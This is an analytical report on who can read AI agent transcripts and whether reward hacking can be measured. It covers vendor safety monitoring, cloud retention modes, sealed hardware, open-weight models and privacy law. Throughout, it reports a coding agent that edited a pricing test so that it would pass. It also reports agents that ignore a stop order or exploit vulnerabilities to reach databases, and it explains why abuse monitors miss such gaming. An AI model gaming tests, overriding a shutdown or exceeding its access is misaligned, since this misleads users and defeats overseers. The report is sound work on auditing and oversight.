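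OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. In August, The Next Web had noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim that the system finds patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. A white paper lets experts look for flaws in the design, but a customer would still need evidence that the software running on its data matches the paper.

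Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made much the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He considered the architecture entirely feasible and verification the hard part. OpenAI's engineers don't treat the problem as solved either. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, includes appeals and software updates among the challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Updates are difficult because a customer who has checked one version still knows little about the next.

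### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS seems to store more than PSP. Prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit logs and can encrypt everything with its own keys. Anthropic says its automated systems analyse "a rolling window of traffic" and does not mention selecting interactions beforehand, so the customer's log is apparently complete for as long as the window lasts.

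When the software detects a potential threat, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from the cloud storage or through an API and add it to the system that holds its other security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check its own logs to find out what happened. No Anthropic employee reviews the alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs at regulated firms that they now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

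Who runs the monitoring depends on how the customer reaches Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment. The beta didn't yet support Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

In September, Anthropic presented customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that says it "has EFS" might have turned on only one of them, so the name alone doesn't establish who can read its logs. The table assumes that all three are turned on.

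| | Anthropic's default for Covered Models | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account |
| What the log contains | All prompts and responses, for at least 30 days | Apparently all prompts and responses in a rolling window | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects, for 30 days |
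| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it turns on its own keys; OpenAI also has a key |
| What reads the content | Automated safety systems | Automated safety systems | Automated safety systems |
| What the developer receives | The content itself, where Anthropic stores it | No prompts or responses; flags go directly to the customer | Category and severity of the alert |
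| Who may read the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, using the customer's own systems |

In an August interview, Gogia said the disagreement was about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. About a week after the interview appeared, Anthropic announced a design that gives the customer both the case and the alert.

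### What the monitors look for

Neither system appears to look for ordinary reward hacking. Anthropic's list of signals covers cyber and biological threats and stolen credentials. OpenAI's covers repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, and threats disguised as routine research.

Both companies also mention misbehaviour by the agent itself. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that ignores an order to stop. Pogorelec reports that EFS can help identify agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting software vulnerabilities to get into internal databases or external systems.

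The examples of agents acting "beyond their users' intentions" all involve unauthorized access or actions. Taken literally, the phrase would also include the wholesaler's edited test, since the programmer wanted the discount back and got a different number in a file. But the wholesaler's agent had permission to open and change every file it touched. It got the purpose of the task wrong, and a monitor that looks for unauthorized activity would not be expected to flag that.

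The two categories do overlap in extreme cases. An agent that broke into a database to copy the expected answers would be both gaming its task and gaining unauthorised access, so EFS might well raise a Safety Case. These alerts would give a skewed picture of reward hacking, because they would include break-ins but rarely simpler hacks such as changing a number in a test.

Developers look for a wider range of misbehaviour when they monitor their own staff's use of their models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use, including automated monitoring after the fact. Anthropic doesn't need a customer's permission to study that traffic.

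### "Trust and safety purposes" and "safety work"

Anthropic could, in principle, use a judge model to count edited tests in the logs it keeps for 30 days by default. Whether it is allowed to do so depends partly on why it keeps the logs, and its description of that purpose has changed.

The June notice already described retention broadly, as "part of our safety work", but it also gave the narrower explanation that Anthropic kept prompts and outputs "for trust and safety purposes". By July, Anthropic had replaced the narrower phrase with "to support our safety work", and it kept that wording in the autumn.

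Neither "trust and safety" nor the newer wording, "safety work", expressly permits or rules out research on model behaviour, and the examples in every version concern misuse by people. A count of edited tests fits "safety work" better, because at an AI company that term can also include studying how models behave, while "trust and safety" in the technology industry usually means dealing with harmful things that users do. It would still be rash to rely on this difference, partly because the wording comes from help pages. Anthropic's Covered Models page refers readers to separate privacy documents for the permitted uses of customers' data, and a business customer would also look to its own agreement.

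The July revision changed the rules on human readers more. In June, Anthropic's employees could see a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. They had to use tools that prevented exporting, copying or downloading. The July version bars staff by default and allows human review only through "a controlled access path". But it gives flagged content as an example of when review can happen, while June's notice gave a complete list. It also omits the sentence about exporting and copying. Anthropic kept the small group of approved reviewers and the tamper-proof log.

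Under the June wording, a researcher at Anthropic could not have read a random sample of unflagged sessions unless each customer had asked for it. The July wording does not prevent Anthropic from approving such a project if its contracts allow it. Nothing in the later versions suggests that Anthropic has approved one.

EFS is stricter, because only automated safety monitoring may read the content on the provider's side, and Anthropic may not use it to train models or classifiers. A judge model that counted edited tests might qualify as safety monitoring, but nobody at Anthropic could open the sessions to check how often it was wrong.

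### From alerts to a rate

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many alerts its system has raised. Such a total wouldn't reveal much about reward hacking, because task gaming isn't on the list of behaviours the monitors look for. It could be added, since the software already reads the transcripts and a judge model could check for edited tests at the same time.

PSP would then have one advantage, because OpenAI already receives the category of each alert and could count alerts by category across customers. To turn those counts into rates, it would also need to know how many interactions the judge had examined and how the system had chosen them. Suppose a customer makes 100,000 requests in a month. The sampling policy stores 1,000 of them at random, and classifiers refer another 500, mostly from long coding sessions that touch on security. The judge finds edited tests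 in 20 of the random requests and 60 of the referred ones. The combined rate is 80 out of 1,500, or 5.3%, but the rate in the random sample is 2%. Choosing the right figure requires knowing why the system stored each record.

Even the 2% would be a share of requests rather than runs, so long runs would carry more weight. A run of 200 requests contributes, on average, 20 times as many requests to the random sample as a run of ten. A request from the middle of a run also contains only the conversation up to that point, so a judge reading it would miss a test edit the agent makes ten steps later. OpenAI could avoid both problems by sampling whole runs or only the last request of each run, but there is little need for either when the goal is to detect attackers.

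EFS has nearly the opposite strengths. If the log is as complete as it seems, the wholesaler could run its own judge over every session in the window, and its programmers could check the doubtful ones against the real pricing rules. It could have done this with the copies on its several hundred laptops, but a single cloud account is much easier to search. Anthropic, however, would learn the results only if the wholesaler reported them.

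The same is true of false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under both systems, the customer's staff do that work, and neither announcement requires them to report their verdicts back. OpenAI invites customers to share material when they appeal, but customers mostly appeal alerts they think are wrong. When an alert correctly flags an edited test, they may just fix the test without telling OpenAI. The cases that reach OpenAI will therefore make its monitor look less accurate than it is.

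The June rule would have made the calculation easier, because Anthropic would have held at least a month of complete transcripts from customers on its own platform and could have drawn a random sample of runs from them. But many banks, hospitals and law firms stayed away because of the rule, so the sample would have missed their work. EFS lets them use the models, but it also keeps their transcripts out of any sample Anthropic could draw.

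Customers have good reason to look for reward hacking in their own logs, because they suffer the resulting errors, such as wrong prices. They have much less reason to report what they find. A bank that reported that an agent had edited 300 tests would help others choose a model, but it would also reveal that its own software had contained 300 faulty tests.

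## Clouds, private servers and open-weight models

A customer can use a model without sending anything to the company that trained it. The wholesaler could use Claude through Amazon, use it inside another company's coding tool, or switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer sees less of the work with each of these options, but another company may see more.

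### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many developers through Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that each developer's models run in a dedicated AWS account that the developer can't access. If the wholesaler's agent used Claude through Bedrock, Claude would propose the edit to the test on machines that Anthropic can't inspect.

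AWS itself may keep a copy. That depends on the model and on a setting that the customer chooses for a single project or for its whole account in a region. AWS's *Data retention* ranks four modes, from least to most permissive:

- `none`: AWS writes no prompts or responses to lasting storage.
- `default`: The model's own policy applies. AWS may keep content to prevent abuse, but the developer doesn't receive it.
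- `aws_review`: AWS may keep content and have people review it, if the developer demands human review as a condition of access.
- `provider_data_share`: The customer permits AWS to share content with the developer. AWS calls this mode "legacy" and says that it shares nothing with developers today.

The customer's mode sets the most data retention they will accept, and each model has a minimum mode. Bedrock rejects the request if the customer's mode is below that minimum. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require at least `aws_review`, so AWS keeps their prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 can be used with `none`, and AWS keeps none of its prompts or responses even if the account is set to `aws_review`.

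The record of a single run can therefore be incomplete. Suppose the wholesaler's main agent runs on Fable and hands the failing test to a subagent on Opus. AWS would keep the main conversation, which might contain only a report that the test now passes, but not the conversation in which the subagent changed the 108.

When Fable 5 came out, AWS passed prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Anthropic, which kept them for up to 30 days. This happened under `provider_data_share`, which AWS's *Data retention* listed in June as the only mode for both models. Content from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Many customers had chosen Bedrock for that reason. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that without this protection, Bedrock was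 just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". AWS has since stopped sharing this content, and Anthropic also tells Bedrock customers that their retained data stays in AWS.

Accounts that opted into sharing in June kept that setting after the reversal, so they still permit Anthropic to receive their transcripts, although AWS isn't sending any. AWS tells these customers they needn't change the setting, but it recommends moving to `aws_review`. That seems wise, because the existing setting appears to let AWS resume sharing without asking them again.

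AWS also runs the safeguards. Its software analyses stored Fable traffic, and its staff may read some of it, though how much is unclear. *Data retention* allows AWS to review any Fable request, while the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged. The difference matters for measuring reward hacking, because staff could read a random sample of ordinary sessions only under the broader wording. Even then, the review is meant to catch abuse, and an agent that edits a pricing test does not violate any terms of use.

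For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. AWS may therefore hold a month of complete Fable sessions but only a small set of flagged GPT sessions. Even if every customer agreed, AWS couldn't fairly compare how often the two models edit tests from these records.

### Claude on Google Cloud

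Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms. In the Google-managed form, Google processes the data within its own boundary. In the Anthropic-managed form, customers use Anthropic's own platform with Google's login and billing. Amazon similarly sells Claude through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data. A customer who buys Claude through a cloud provider may therefore not know which company has its transcripts.

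Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the most capable models from other developers for up to 30 days. This applies to every version of Fable and Mythos and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, so Google, unlike AWS, should have complete sessions from both developers. But it keeps them "for the sole purpose of monitoring for abuse", which probably doesn't permit it to count edited tests.

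Google logs less for its own models. For most of them, it logs prompts only when a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. By default, it doesn't log prompts from customers who have a master agreement with Google Cloud. Google therefore wouldn't have those customers' ordinary sessions, although it is both the developer and the cloud company.

Google's account of who runs the safeguards conflicts with Anthropic's. Google says that "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools on the logs, and that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must turn on sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud, and Pogorelec reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Google operates the safeguards on Google-managed Claude. Google's sharing requirement names only the first versions of the two models, so it may be left over from June. Customers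 who need to know should get the answer in writing.

Google Cloud lets customers log their own Claude requests and responses for 30 days, so they don't have to rely on the platform's copy. It suggests using the logs to track misuse by the customers' users. The wholesaler could also use them to look for misbehaviour by the agent, since it decides how its logs are used.

### Coding tools as log holders

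Many programmers use a model through a product made by a company other than the model's developer. The product's maker writes some of the instructions, chooses which files to include and forwards the request, so it can see at least as much as the developer. Its privacy promises often limit what the developer may keep more strictly than what the maker itself may keep.

One example is Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, customers who turn on Privacy Mode get zero data retention from all the model providers, except for conversations that trigger a provider's abuse detectors. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from Britain's environment department, distinguishes two versions of the mode. The older one keeps all code off Cursor's servers. The current one still requires zero retention from the model providers but lets Cursor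 store some encrypted code to support features such as Background Agents and Memories.

If the wholesaler's programmer gives the failing test to one of these background agents, Anthropic may keep nothing, while Cursor stores some of the code. The feature used determines whether what Cursor stores is enough to reconstruct the run. Another agent, Grok Bot, can leave files on a cloud computer. Cursor describes Grok Bot as a separate product with its own data flows, so a privacy setting in the editor may not apply to those files.

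GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has gone further by training models on data from its coding assistant, Copilot. Since April 24, 2026, it has used the prompts, outputs, code snippets and file names of people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub can share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. When Copilot runs a model from another developer, GitHub may therefore know more about how that model behaves than the developer does.

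A toolmaker in this position, unlike any single developer, could compare how often different models edited tests while doing similar work for similar people. But it would hardly be a neutral auditor, since Cursor counts itself among the model providers and GitHub wants the data to improve its models. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, justified the change by saying that training on data from Microsoft's employees had raised acceptance rates, a measure that would count the wholesaler's edited test as a success if the programmer kept it.

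GitHub's data would also lack most company work, because the change doesn't affect Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers. The wholesaler's transcript would be included only if its programmer used a personal plan.

In September, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks companies' terms, noted that the terms for Kiro, AWS's coding tool, now mention retention and possible human review when the user selects certain models. The stated purpose is again to detect abuse.

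### Sealed hardware

With all of these services, a company's software handles the prompt in readable form, and the company promises to limit what happens next. Confidential computing tries to replace part of that promise with the kind of isolated, self-certifying hardware Miller describes. The hardware's certificate, called an attestation, contains a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and is signed with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches the expected software, the customer's program encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can read it, then sends it.

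On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun piloting a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted outside the isolated hardware, and that in theory OpenAI's own engineers can't read them while the model is working. OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date, so Private Inference hides very little traffic so far. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), citing OpenAI's product page, reports that the product is in alpha, an early stage of testing, and has no public price.

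The Chinese news site describes it as a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to being unable to look. That is the aim, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists several things customers still have to trust, including the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring systems. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, more sharply. Apple runs the service and also designs the chips used to verify it, so a customer who doubts Apple gains little from Apple's signature.

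Abuse monitoring complicates Private Inference for OpenAI, which offers it alongside Private Safety Processing. In the latter, software reads content and sends OpenAI a limited signal about any risk. Attestation can show a customer exactly which program is in the sealed area, but the customer, or an expert it trusts, must still read that program to find out how much information it releases.

An auditor loses more with sealed hardware than under an ordinary zero-retention contract. If a developer has only promised that its staff won't read transcripts, it can ask a customer to waive the promise for a month and then collect a sample from its own servers. With sealed hardware, the developer would have to write different software, the customer would have to accept that software's new fingerprint, and only later sessions would be available. The customer can still keep its own copy, because the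 response has to leave the sealed area for the agent to act on it. Sealed hardware might help an audit by certifying that a judge model had processed real sessions and released only the totals.

Private Inference is for business customers, but OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes building private inference and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices as well as the API, to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI". Consumer conversations are among the easiest for a developer to study now. If sealed inference became the default for them, the developer would lose this way of observing its models, which contracts already restrict for business customers' data.

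### Proprietary models on the customer's premises

A bank may want to run a closed model on machines in its own building. The developer usually objects because it doesn't want the bank to be able to copy the trained parameters. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how sealed hardware can protect them. The developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and the system decrypts it only after attestation. The bank can then use the model without being able to read it or having to send the developer any prompts.

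The developer then learns only what the contract requires the bank to send back. The contract might require usage counts for billing, but these wouldn't show whether an agent edited a test. The bank can record every request because its own programs send them.

An outsider can't read the bank's transcripts or the model's parameters. A researcher can still test the model if the developer sells the same version through its API. If the bank has a special version, outsiders can't test it and must rely entirely on the bank and the developer for any published claim about how it behaves.

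### Open-weight models

Of these deployment modes, open-weight models give the developer the least information about use. Once someone has downloaded the parameters, the model can run without connecting to the developer's servers. The developer doesn't know how many copies are running, who runs them or what for. No central record of their use exists, so the developer has none to publish or give to a regulator.

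There may still be thousands of separate records. If the wholesaler rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host receives every prompt and can log it regardless of its privacy settings, as Dragos showed with planted secrets. A wholesaler that runs the model on its own server decides what to keep. It could save every transcript for ten years, including all the reasoning the model writes out, which developers of closed models often hide or shorten. If it leaves logging off, the transcript is lost when the agent's program closes.

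Some hosts run open-weight models only in sealed hardware. Phala's *Inférence privée* describes a common format in which several of these hosts, serving models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, can issue an attestation report and a signed receipt for a request. A customer could store the receipt with its own transcript. In a later dispute over what the agent did, the receipt might help show which service handled the request, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's output was correct, such as whether £120 was the right price.

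With open-weight models, outsiders lose records of use, but access to the model partly makes up for the loss. A researcher can download the model, rebuild the wholesaler's pricing code with its missing discount, and run the agent on it a thousand times. The researcher can then read every transcript, add a rule against editing tests, and run the whole experiment again. Nobody has to grant access or approve the results. These runs meet all four conditions for an audit. A sceptic can also repeat the experiment with exactly the same parameters, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw the version that the researcher tested.

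The results hold for the researcher's runs, but the wholesaler may be running a rather different system. Companies often train a downloaded model further, compress it to fit cheaper hardware or add their own instructions, and any of these changes could make it edit tests more or less often. The researcher also has to guess which tasks people give it. If the agent edits the test in 40 of 1,000 runs on an invented pricing problem, the rate for that problem is 4%. The rate might be a tenth of that in an office where most of the work is writing new code and few tests fail.

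Closed models have nearly the reverse problem. The developer may have real sessions from some customers, but outsiders can't obtain the model itself and must test it through a service the developer controls.

### How much use falls in each mode

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of AI use by deployment mode. Developers and cloud providers each know their own traffic, but neither can count what people run on private machines.

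The partial figures are hard to interpret. Phala says its models handled 41.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day through OpenRouter in late October 2026. Agents use tokens quickly because they resend the conversation with each request. Phala's traffic would amount to about 21,000 agent runs a day if a typical request contained 50,000 tokens and a run took 40 requests, or about 21 million short chats a day if each chat used 2,000 tokens. The figure also covers only one host's traffic through one router, and it may be out of date, since OpenRouter later removed some hosts, apparently including Phala.

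The evidence for the direction of change is better than the evidence for its size. The Fortune article *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing interest in "sovereign AI", meaning a company's control over its own chips, cloud systems and models, but gives no numbers. An adviser to companies told Forlini that many clients had "an almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day rule. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had warned businesses that they could lose their know-how by relying on the leading AI developers. Both companies have products to sell to businesses that heed this warning, and most of the other people Forlini quotes are also suppliers or advisers.

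Forlini writes that many security experts fear even developers that don't train on enterprise data might have subtler ways to learn from how customers work, and might use the lessons in future models. An audit for reward hacking could be one of those ways, even if it is done for a good reason.

Many companies will not move to open models, because doing so takes more technical skill and the models may be weaker at work such as coding or financial analysis. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, described the move as "trading control for responsibility". That responsibility includes record-keeping. A company that runs its own model can keep better transcripts than any developer has and share them with anyone it chooses, but only if it has turned on logging.

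In the table, "with consent" means that the customer hands over its own copy. The table omits outside researchers because they need consent from the customer or another lawful holder in every row.

| Where the model runs | Developer | Cloud, toolmaker or host | Customer | Nobody can read it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, ordinary terms | By default, for purposes in the contract | No such party | By default, from its own copy | The developer's and customer's copies have expired |
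| Fable on Bedrock, without zero retention | With consent | By default: AWS's software, and its staff at least for flagged traffic | By default, from its own copy | AWS's 30 days are over and the customer's copy is gone |
| Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | With consent | With consent | By default, from its own copy | The customer kept no copy |
| Coding tool with zero retention at the developer | With consent, apart from abuse flags | By default, for whatever the tool stores | By default, from its own copy | The tool stored nothing and the customer's copy is gone |
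| Private Inference, as designed | With consent | With consent | By default, from its own copy | The customer kept no copy |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | With consent | No such party | By default, if it logs | The customer kept no log |
| Open-weight model at an ordinary host | With consent | By default, if the host logs | By default, from its own copy | Neither the host nor the customer kept a copy |
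| Open-weight model at a sealed host | With consent | With consent | By default, from its own copy | The customer kept no copy |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | With consent | No such party | By default, if it logs | The customer kept no log |

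## What the law requires to be kept, deleted or shown

By default, contracts and product settings determine who has a transcript, but statutes and courts can override them. Data-protection law can require a company to delete transcripts, and a court can order it to keep them even if it has promised to delete them. As of December 2026, no law in the EU or the US appears to give anyone a general right to read business customers' transcripts to measure how often a model reward hacks, although several laws partly provide for this.

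### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The wholesaler's transcript probably contains some, such as the programmer's name in a file path or real orders the agent opened while looking for the bug, though the edited price in the test isn't personal data. The wholesaler charges in pounds, so the British version of the regulation would probably apply, but the two are nearly identical on the points that matter here.

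Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). It may use only the data necessary for those purposes (data minimisation) and must delete or anonymise the data when it is no longer necessary for them (storage limitation). The regulation sets no maximum number of days. A developer can keep transcripts for a month if it can justify doing so, but needing them to catch attackers doesn't automatically justify using them to study the model.

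Counting the tests that an agent edited is easier to justify than most secondary uses of transcripts. Article 5 of the GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the company applies safeguards such as replacing names with codes. It also allows longer storage for those purposes. The regulation's preamble adds that statistical results must not be used to support decisions about particular people. An audit of the model fits within that limit, but a manager's attempt to find out which programmer approved an edit does not.

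The bigger obstacle is Article 28. The wholesaler is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic, the developer, is a "processor", which handles the data for the wholesaler and only on its documented instructions. The allowance for statistics widens what a controller may do, but it doesn't release a processor from its instructions. If Anthropic decided on its own to search the wholesaler's sessions for reward hacking, it would become a controller for that search and would need its own legal basis. The wholesaler can avoid the problem by instructing Anthropic to do the count.

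Article 28 also lets a customer audit its processor or send an auditor to do so. A hospital could use this right to check whether a developer deletes its transcripts, which it can't establish by planting secrets. But the right covers only the processor's duties under the GDPR, and editing a pricing test doesn't breach any of them.

Legislators can authorize the use of personal data for a particular kind of audit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's July amendments to its AI law extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The amendments created no such basis for detecting reward hacking.

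### Patients and clients

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and the "business associates" that handle patient information for them. Business associates may use the information only as their contracts permit or the law requires, and generally no more of it than they need for the job. They may store it if they protect it, so OpenAI goes further than the statute by insisting on special retention settings for customers covered by HIPAA. HIPAA's six-year retention rule applies to compliance documents, such as policies, and doesn't require anyone to keep an agent's transcripts.

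Auditors can see patient information once it has been de-identified, because the law no longer protects it. A hospital can de-identify it by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, as long as it doesn't know of any way to identify a patient from the rest. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. Removing the identifiers is manageable in a database, where each has its own column, but much harder in a transcript, where a patient's name may appear in an error message or a file name. A developer acting as a business associate also needs the hospital's permission to remove the identifiers itself.

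Lawyers face a stricter rule, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most US states have adopted in some form. It bars a lawyer from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. It has exceptions, such as to prevent a death or obey a court order, but none for measuring how software behaves. A law firm can audit its own agents because its staff may already read the files. To show a transcript to an outside researcher, it would need consent from every client whose information the agent had opened. The firm could probably run a judge model on its own servers and release the totals, as long as they revealed nothing about a client.

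### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a US statute from 1986, bars some providers from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. The government can obtain those contents with a warrant or, in some cases, lesser legal process, but US courts have generally refused to let private litigants subpoena them from a provider. If the Act covers AI companies, outsiders would have serious difficulty getting transcripts from them.

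It isn't clear whether the Act protects a programmer's prompts to a model. The Act covers two kinds of service, and Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind. An "electronic communication service" lets users send and receive messages. A programmer who prompts a model is using such a service in a loose sense, but the message goes to the provider's own machine rather than to another person. If that makes the provider the intended recipient, the provider can consent to disclosure, and the Act gives the programmer little protection.

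A "remote computing service" offers storage or processing to the public. An API fits that description well, since a customer sends it files and gets back processed output. But the Act protects this content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it and has no authority to access it for other purposes. A developer's claim to be covered is therefore weak if its terms let it train on a user's chats, and strong if they bar its staff from ever reading them. Terms that bar staff from reading the chats could also make it unlawful for the developer to show the transcripts to anyone else.

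The customer can consent to the disclosure of its own transcripts, because the Act gives that right to subscribers to a remote computing service. The Act also doesn't stop the wholesaler from publishing its own logs or a developer from reading what it holds, because the limits on providers apply to disclosure to others.

### Logging duties that start in 2027

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a transcript. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, in enough detail to help people spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially data-protection law, provides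 otherwise. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

An Article 12 log could contain much less than a transcript. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Other systems have to log only events relevant to those aims. A log showing that an agent changed a file at 10:14 and that all the tests then passed might satisfy the law, but it would omit the instructions and reasoning an auditor needs.

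These duties do not cover an ordinary coding agent. The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not fixing a discount calculation. If the wholesaler bought software to monitor and rate its programmers' performance, that software would normally count as high-risk. The wholesaler would then have to keep the monitoring software's logs, but not those of the coding agent that edited the test.

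Suppose a bank uses a coding agent to build software that decides who gets a loan. Under the AI Act, the loan software is high-risk, but the agent ordinarily isn't. If the agent edited a test to hide a mistake in the scoring, the Act would require the bank to keep logs of the loan software in operation, but not the transcript of the session in which the agent edited the test.

None of these logging duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to National Law Review, the regulation moved the deadline for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical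 standards before the duties began. Those standards may also determine how much a log must contain.

### Twenty million chats

A court can impose a duty to keep records much faster. In the US, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If the wholesaler were American and a shop threatened to sue over the £12 overcharges, it would have to stop its laptops from deleting the agent's sessions after 30 days.

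The largest known order of this kind for AI records came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar suits. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

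In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented. It argued that the order forced it to break its commitment to let users control their conversations, and that no evidence justified this. The objection has some force, because people who had deleted a chat about an illness or a divorce had no part in the lawsuit, and most had presumably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article.

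According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who didn't have zero data retention (ZDR). It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. The order didn't affect ZDR traffic because it barred OpenAI from deleting stored data but didn't require new logs, and OpenAI had stored none of that traffic. If the wholesaler's agent had edited the test in June 2025 on ordinary API terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the session indefinitely. Under ZDR, OpenAI still wouldn't have retained it.

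Only a small legal and security team at OpenAI could open the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations, so it could not be used to study the model. A safety researcher at the company who wanted to count edited tests would not have been allowed to read the months of transcripts it held.

In October 2025, the court approved a negotiated change. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) reports that the change ended OpenAI's continuing duty to retain data but required it to keep what it had already set aside. OpenAI says the duty ended on September 26. It said it would still hold some data from April to September 2025, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

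The publishers also wanted to read chats, mainly from the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the negotiation. In July 2025, the publishers asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed by its own software, and the publishers accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and on January 5, 2026, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

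Wang and Stein's reasoning would apply quite well to an audit of reward hacking. They reasoned that chats that copied nothing were still relevant, partly because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence and would be needed to calculate any rate of copying. The judges thought users were protected well enough by the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. Stein also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. National Law Review points out that when one side runs the search and delivers the results, the other can't check whether the search missed anything.

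In October 2026, OpenAI used the sample in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about 1.2 per million, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. This is one side's argument, but the other side's experts could do their own analysis. Under OpenAI's search proposal, the publishers would have had to trust the company's search to find every match.

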